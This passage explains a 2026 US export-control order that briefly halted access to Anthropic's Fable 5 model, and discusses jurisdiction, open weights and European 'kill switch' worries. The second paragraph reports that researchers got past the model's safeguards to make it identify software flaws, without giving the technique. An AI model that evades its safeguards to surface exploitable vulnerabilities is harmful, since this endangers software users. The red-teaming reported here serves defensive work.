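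The order was an export control. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even if the technology never leaves the country. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the department's letter of 30 June ending the licence requirement.

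The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replies that less capable models could find the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order didn't cover. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it also trained a new safeguard that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

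Anthropic couldn't sell its best model during those weeks, even though it still had the model's weights and all its chips. To get permission, it agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on rules for future models and report malicious use. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions, and that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. This suggests a government may not need a formal order to restrict a model.

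This power works best on a company within the government's jurisdiction that keeps its weights private. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, an order three days later couldn't have stopped people from running copies they had already downloaded. Foreign competition also limits it. President Trump told reporters that he didn't want restrictions on American developers to leave the country second to China, according to Business Standard.

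Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to develop its own AI. Owning more chips wouldn't have given a European company access to Fable 5 in June. But with enough chips, it could have run a weaker open-weight model, such as Kimi K2.6, in its own data centre, if that model was good enough for its work.
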